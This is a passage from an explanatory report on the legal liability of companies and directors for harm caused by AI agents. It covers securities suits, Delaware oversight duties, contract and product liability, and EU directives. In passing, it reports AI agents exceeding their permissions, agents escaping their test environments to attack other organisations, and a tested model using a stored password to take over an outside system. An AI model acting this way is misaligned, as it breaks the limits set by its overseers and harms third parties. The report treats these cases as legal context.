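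The closest thing to a suit over agents' own conduct was brought by four organisations, not investors. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of breaking California's unfair competition law. It describes agents that escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The plaintiffs want a court order, not compensation for a fall in share prices.

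Investors sue after a share price falls sharply, and no known agent failure has clearly caused such a fall. This probably explains the lack of securities suits over agents. According to Cornerstone, the typical company that faced a securities suit in the first half of 2026 had lost 23% of its market value when the bad news came out. Alphabet's shares fell far less after Google confirmed the Gemini incidents.

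Lawyers disagree about how well AI suits do in court. The Alston & Bird lawyers looked at nine rulings issued up to mid-2025 and found that courts had dismissed every case in whole or in part, a rate they considered about average. Lawyers at BFA, writing in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), claim that AI suits are dismissed less often than other securities suits and settle more often. Each firm's view favors its clients, but both could be right, because a case that loses nine of its ten claims counts as "dismissed in part" and the company may still have to settle the tenth.

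Investor suits have had mixed results in 2026. Besides CrowdStrike, the data company Innodata won a dismissal in April, though the investors may try again. In September, UiPath, which sells automation software, permanently defeated a suit over its business strategy, according to Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*. In July, the health company formerly called Sema4 agreed to pay $4.8 million to investors who said its AI data platform didn't exist (Law360's *Health Data Co. Inks $4.8M Settlement To End Investor Suit*).

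Settlements have mostly been small. Shah and colleagues found eight by January 2026, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for all securities class actions. The online seller Aterian paid the smallest, $1.3 million. Its filing had described software that could "autonomously market and sell products", but former employees said people did the work by hand. The self-driving truck company TuSimple paid the largest, $189 million. Eight cases are too few to predict what a suit over an agent would be worth.

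The SEC has been less active than private investors. Bloomberg Government counted 23 AI-related cases that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all of them small. Most of the others involved outright scams, such as stock market debuts that never took place.

### Suing in Europe

EU law requires each member state to make someone, such as the company or its directors, liable for a misleading prospectus, but leaves most of the details to national law. In Germany, investors can generally claim if they bought within six months of the listing. A company there can escape liability by showing that it didn't know about the error and wasn't grossly negligent. If the retailer's agent had forged the approvals, that defence might succeed, but it wouldn't be available to the company under Section 11.

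The rules for annual reports vary more. The EU's Transparency Directive requires member states to apply their own liability laws to companies or their directors, but it doesn't set a standard of fault. French investors can rely on the general law of negligence. German investors usually have to show something close to deliberate wrongdoing, unless the company also failed to announce inside information on time.

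European shareholders can't always sue in the US instead, because the Supreme Court limited Rule 10b-5 to shares listed on US exchanges and other purchases made in the US in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). An investor who bought SAP shares in New York could sue under the rule over a false statement about SAP's AI agents, but one who bought them in Frankfurt would have to rely on German law.

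## Can filings help hold directors and companies responsible for harm an agent causes?

Companies write their filings for people who buy and sell shares, but two other groups may want to use them after an agent causes harm. Shareholders who sue the directors on the company's behalf need to show what the directors knew or ignored, and outsiders such as customers and suppliers need to show that the company is responsible for what its software did.

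### The duty of oversight

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even if their headquarters are elsewhere. One of these duties, the duty of oversight, comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees were accused of paying doctors for referrals.

Directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any system that brings important information to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, the law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Both require bad faith, so a director who tried to oversee the company but did it poorly isn't liable. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior executives within their own areas of work.

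These suits are "derivative", which means that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit because Blue Bell had food safety controls and the shareholder seemed to be complaining only that they worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because the complaint described a board that had no system of its own for overseeing food safety, one of the most central risks for a company that depended on ice cream. According to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the complaint alleged that no committee was responsible for food safety, that the board had no regular time set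 aside to discuss it, and that managers had no instructions to report on it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) notes that the committee's charter didn't list aircraft safety and that the committee received no regular briefings on it. The directors had also publicly claimed credit for safety monitoring they hadn't done, and the court held this against them. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

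### Getting the board's records

Shareholders usually need internal documents before they can write a convincing complaint. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them demand some if they can show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. A news report about an agent's failure might be enough, especially if it contradicts the company's 10-K.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law also lists what they can normally get, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials given to directors "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee.

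Emails and an agent's logs aren't on the list. A court can order a company to hand over other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. But if the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which might include emails.

The phrase "actions taken" could matter for AI agents. If executives show a committee slides about a purchasing agent's errors, and the committee listens but decides nothing, the company could argue that the slides aren't on the list because the committee took no action.

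### What charters, risk factors and minutes can prove

A board committee's charter helps show what the directors thought their job was. If it requires the committee to review the company's AI agents every year and the minutes contain no review, the directors will find it hard to say they didn't know the job was theirs. The charter can be used as evidence of this even though charters often disclaim any legal force. Leaving agents out of the charter may not protect directors either, since the court in the 2021 Boeing case counted an omission from a charter against them. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) recommends that boards state in the responsible committee's charter that it oversees agents, partly because a shareholder inspecting the company's records will look there.

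The law sets a minimum for how boards oversee some subjects, such as finances. According to Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, directors whose audit committee meets the rules can reasonably expect a court not to find that they utterly failed to oversee the company's finances. No comparable rule sets a minimum for overseeing AI.

A risk factor is weaker evidence. Directors who signed the 10-K can hardly deny having heard of a danger it describes, but they could know that agents may exceed their permissions without knowing that any agent had. To claim that directors ignored a warning, shareholders need a "red flag", meaning a sign of a specific, serious problem.

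Missing minutes can count against directors. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court assumed that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was not in the records, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). A committee that discussed an agent for an hour but recorded nothing could look the same as one that never discussed it.

Coleman and colleagues say that minutes that only note an "update" on AI, with no action taken, give directors no protection. They contrast these with minutes that show directors asking about a backlog of model checks, requesting written answers within 30 days and scheduling a follow-up.

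AI agents can also change what reaches the board. If a company uses an agent to spot suspicious payments, the agent may fail to raise an alarm, and directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never received. Matera suggests that in such cases courts should look for signs that the monitoring had failed, such as a sudden fall in the number of alerts or whistleblower complaints that the system hadn't detected.

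### Why most of these suits fail

*Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge who decided *Caremark* as calling this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". One reason is that the shareholder has to show bad faith. Another is that the right to sue belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to use it. To sue without the board's approval, a shareholder usually has to show that at least half of its members couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. On a ten-member board, that can mean making detailed allegations of bad faith against five people.

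A second Boeing suit shows how hard it remains to hold directors responsible. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders accused the directors of ignoring warnings about manufacturing. The judge who had let the first case proceed dismissed this one in August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and colleagues) reports that Boeing's records described detailed safety reports to the board and what managers had done in response. The judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" and refused to treat those reports as evidence of disloyalty.

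Nelles and colleagues represented Boeing, so they have an interest in reading the ruling broadly. But their reading fits the first case. Boeing's directors were exposed to liability when the records suggested that they hadn't asked about safety, and protected when the records showed regular reports and responses.

Very few of these cases reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the trial in a suit against Meta's directors, which opened in July 2025, was perhaps the first oversight trial involving a director of a public company. The shareholders sought $8 billion over failures to protect users' privacy. The parties settled on the second day for $190 million, an amount that became known later.

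No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Some shareholders have since brought derivative suits in California over how companies trained AI. One, filed on 11 November against 13 Alphabet directors and officers, alleges that Google trained models on pirated works and collected people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). Another, filed against Apple's leaders in August, makes similar claims about copyright (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). Neither suit appears to concern agents' actions, and nobody has proved the allegations.

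Lawyers disagree about how easily AI will fit existing law. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that merely deciding to build or deploy AI engages the duty of oversight. That is true in a weak sense, because directors should always be able to learn about important risks, but a court would not necessarily treat an agent that books meeting rooms as seriously as aircraft safety.

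### The retailer's directors

The invented retailer lost $25 million after a manager switched off the approval step and an agent ordered $40 million of coats. A shareholder could try to recover that money from the directors on the company's behalf. This would be difficult mainly because ordering too many coats is a business mistake, and Delaware courts are much more willing to examine how a board oversees legal compliance than how it judges business risks.

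Suppose instead that some of the coats were for small children and had hood drawstrings, which US regulators class as a substantial hazard because they can strangle a child. An employee who approved large orders would have checked for them, but the agent didn't. This failure concerns product safety, as at Blue Bell and Boeing, and whether the directors could be held responsible would depend heavily on the board's records.

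| What the records show | Likely effect on an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| No committee is responsible for product safety, and the minutes never mention it | A plausible claim that the board had no reporting system |
| A committee received safety reports every quarter and asked questions, but nobody told it about the approval step | Probably dismissed, because the directors had tried to stay informed |
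| In April, a report told the committee that large orders were skipping safety checks, and the minutes record no response | A plausible claim that the directors ignored a red flag |
| The 10-K warned that "AI systems may make errors" | Little effect by itself |

The 10-K's specific statement that an employee approves every order above $100,000 would help the shareholder in the third case. It would show that the directors had signed a statement about a control that, according to the April report, wasn't working. In the second case, it would show only that the directors had believed something false.

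### Who answers to outsiders

An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money, so someone harmed by one has to sue a company or a human being. The company that used the agent is the natural first choice, just as a warehouse's owner would be if its forklift injured a visitor.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as strongly to software that a company has authorised to act.

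Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, seems to take a similar view. According to Free Press Journal, he rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that responsibility falls on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible when a tool does something nobody could have predicted.

The legal questions that Anthropic described to investors as unsettled include whether, and when, an agent's action binds the company that deployed it. This matters to the retailer's coat supplier, because the retailer might refuse to pay on the ground that nobody had authorised the order.

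The supplier would probably win. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The retailer chose to let the agent place orders, and if it had paid for earlier ones, the supplier had good reason to trust the next. The supplier couldn't see the retailer's internal settings. It could even cite the 10-K's statement that an employee approves every order above $100,000, because anyone receiving a larger order could reasonably assume an employee had approved it.

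### Product liability, negligence and disclaimers

If the coat injures a child, the parents have a simpler claim than the supplier does. In most US states, a shop that sells a dangerously defective product is liable for injuries even if it was careful, so it makes little difference whether an agent or a person ordered the coat.

Suing the developer of an agent is harder. According to Almazora, Anthropic expects it could face claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn. Anthropic told investors that courts haven't settled whether AI systems are products or services. If an agent is a product, the claimant mainly has to show that it was defective, but if it is a service, the claimant usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult without access to the developer's records.

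Calling software a service rather than a product may protect companies less than they hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) argues that this defence loses much of its force once claimants describe the software as a familiar product with missing safeguards. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Such cases are about conversations, and an agent that deletes files or moves money would raise different questions about who authorised it.

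US courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, which is a particular problem when AI agents cause the harm. If the retailer's agent checked a competitor's prices so often that it crashed the competitor's website for a weekend, a negligence claim for the lost sales might fail because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts allow claims for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He also wants courts to borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a claimant rely on the fact that something plainly went wrong without identifying the exact defect.

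Contracts can shift the loss between the developer and its customers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as leaving users with very limited recourse if they act on inaccurate answers from Claude. But Anthropic warned investors that its caps on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents. A contract also generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the developer's terms might stop the retailer from recovering its $25 million but wouldn't bind an injured child.

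### A warning to investors as evidence

Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. A filing can help show foreseeability, because US evidence rules generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. A company that warned investors about a danger can't easily argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

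Filings are more useful when they are more specific. Almazora reports that one of the models in Anthropic's failed security tests found a stored password and used it to take over an outside organisation's system. If Claude later did the same at a hospital, the hospital could use that passage to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. Apple's general warning that agents might enter systems without authorisation would prove less about any particular agent.

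The two sides may not dispute foreseeability, though, because by late 2026 newspapers had reported so many cases of agents exceeding their limits that few companies could claim to be surprised. The harder question is what a careful company would have done about the risk. Most risk factors don't help answer it, but a few come closer. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A claimant could ask why the company would release a model in that situation.

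A 10-K published after an accident doesn't prove what the company knew beforehand, unless it describes earlier events. If the retailer's next filing says that employees now approve every large order, the injured child's family generally can't use that change to prove negligence. US courts exclude such evidence to avoid discouraging companies from making safety improvements.

A company's duty to be careful comes from what it does and whom it might hurt, so a warning to investors doesn't create a new duty to customers. The Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that only people who bought or sold securities can bring private claims under Rule 10b-5, so a customer whose files an agent deleted can't sue under that rule, however misleading the 10-K was.

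A warning in a filing also doesn't satisfy a company's existing duty to warn users. If a developer should have told users that its agent sometimes deletes files, a sentence on page 60 of a prospectus doesn't replace a message on the screen. That sentence might even help the users' claim, because it would show that the company understood the danger well enough to tell investors.

### The EU's new product liability law

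The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, answering a question that Anthropic says is open in the US. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive also helps with evidence:

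- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs.
- If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link, or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to the injured person.

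The directive covers a narrow range of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property is excluded if it was used only for work, and data is excluded if it was used for work at all. A developer could be liable under the directive if its agent wiped a family's photos, but not if the agent sent a small supplier's money to a stranger, because that is a financial loss to a business. Most of the agent failures that companies warn about would cause this kind of loss.

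The directive also focuses on those who make or import products rather than those who use them. If a French retailer imported the coats with dangerous drawstrings from outside the EU, it would be liable for a child's injury as the importer. If the retailer's AI agent wrongly cancelled a customer's refund, the directive wouldn't apply, and the customer would rely on contract or consumer law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove that a company was at fault, even if the company only used AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore still depend on national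 law. Courts in many EU countries order much less disclosure than US courts do, so a precise public statement about an agent could help a European claimant more than a US one, but European annual reports seldom contain such statements.

### Do lawsuits teach companies to write less?

The website The State of AI argues that candid risk factors give opposing lawyers an admission. If so, a company that studies these cases will describe its agents more vaguely next year. Anthropic has the same worry, and its lawyers could have avoided part of the problem by describing the failed tests in one general sentence.

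The argument is strongest for a company that sells or uses agents and is under little pressure to explain them. Its customers won't notice if the risk factors become vaguer, and a general warning still gives the company some protection. Injured people would lose a convenient piece of evidence.

In the US, once a lawsuit gets past the early stages, the company usually has to hand over relevant emails, logs and test results, and these will prove far more than its 10-K. The filing matters most before that point, when the claimant has little other evidence. It can show which executive was responsible for an agent or which limits to ask about.

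Directors have the opposite incentive for board records, because detail can protect them. Boeing's directors were in trouble in 2021 because their records contained too little about safety, and they won in 2026 largely because their records contained a lot about it. Coleman and colleagues, who advise companies, call a company's board records its "primary shield". A well-advised board would therefore keep detailed minutes about the company's agents while its lawyers kept the 10-K general. Shareholders who demanded the minutes could learn a good deal from them, but an injured customer would have to sue before getting them.
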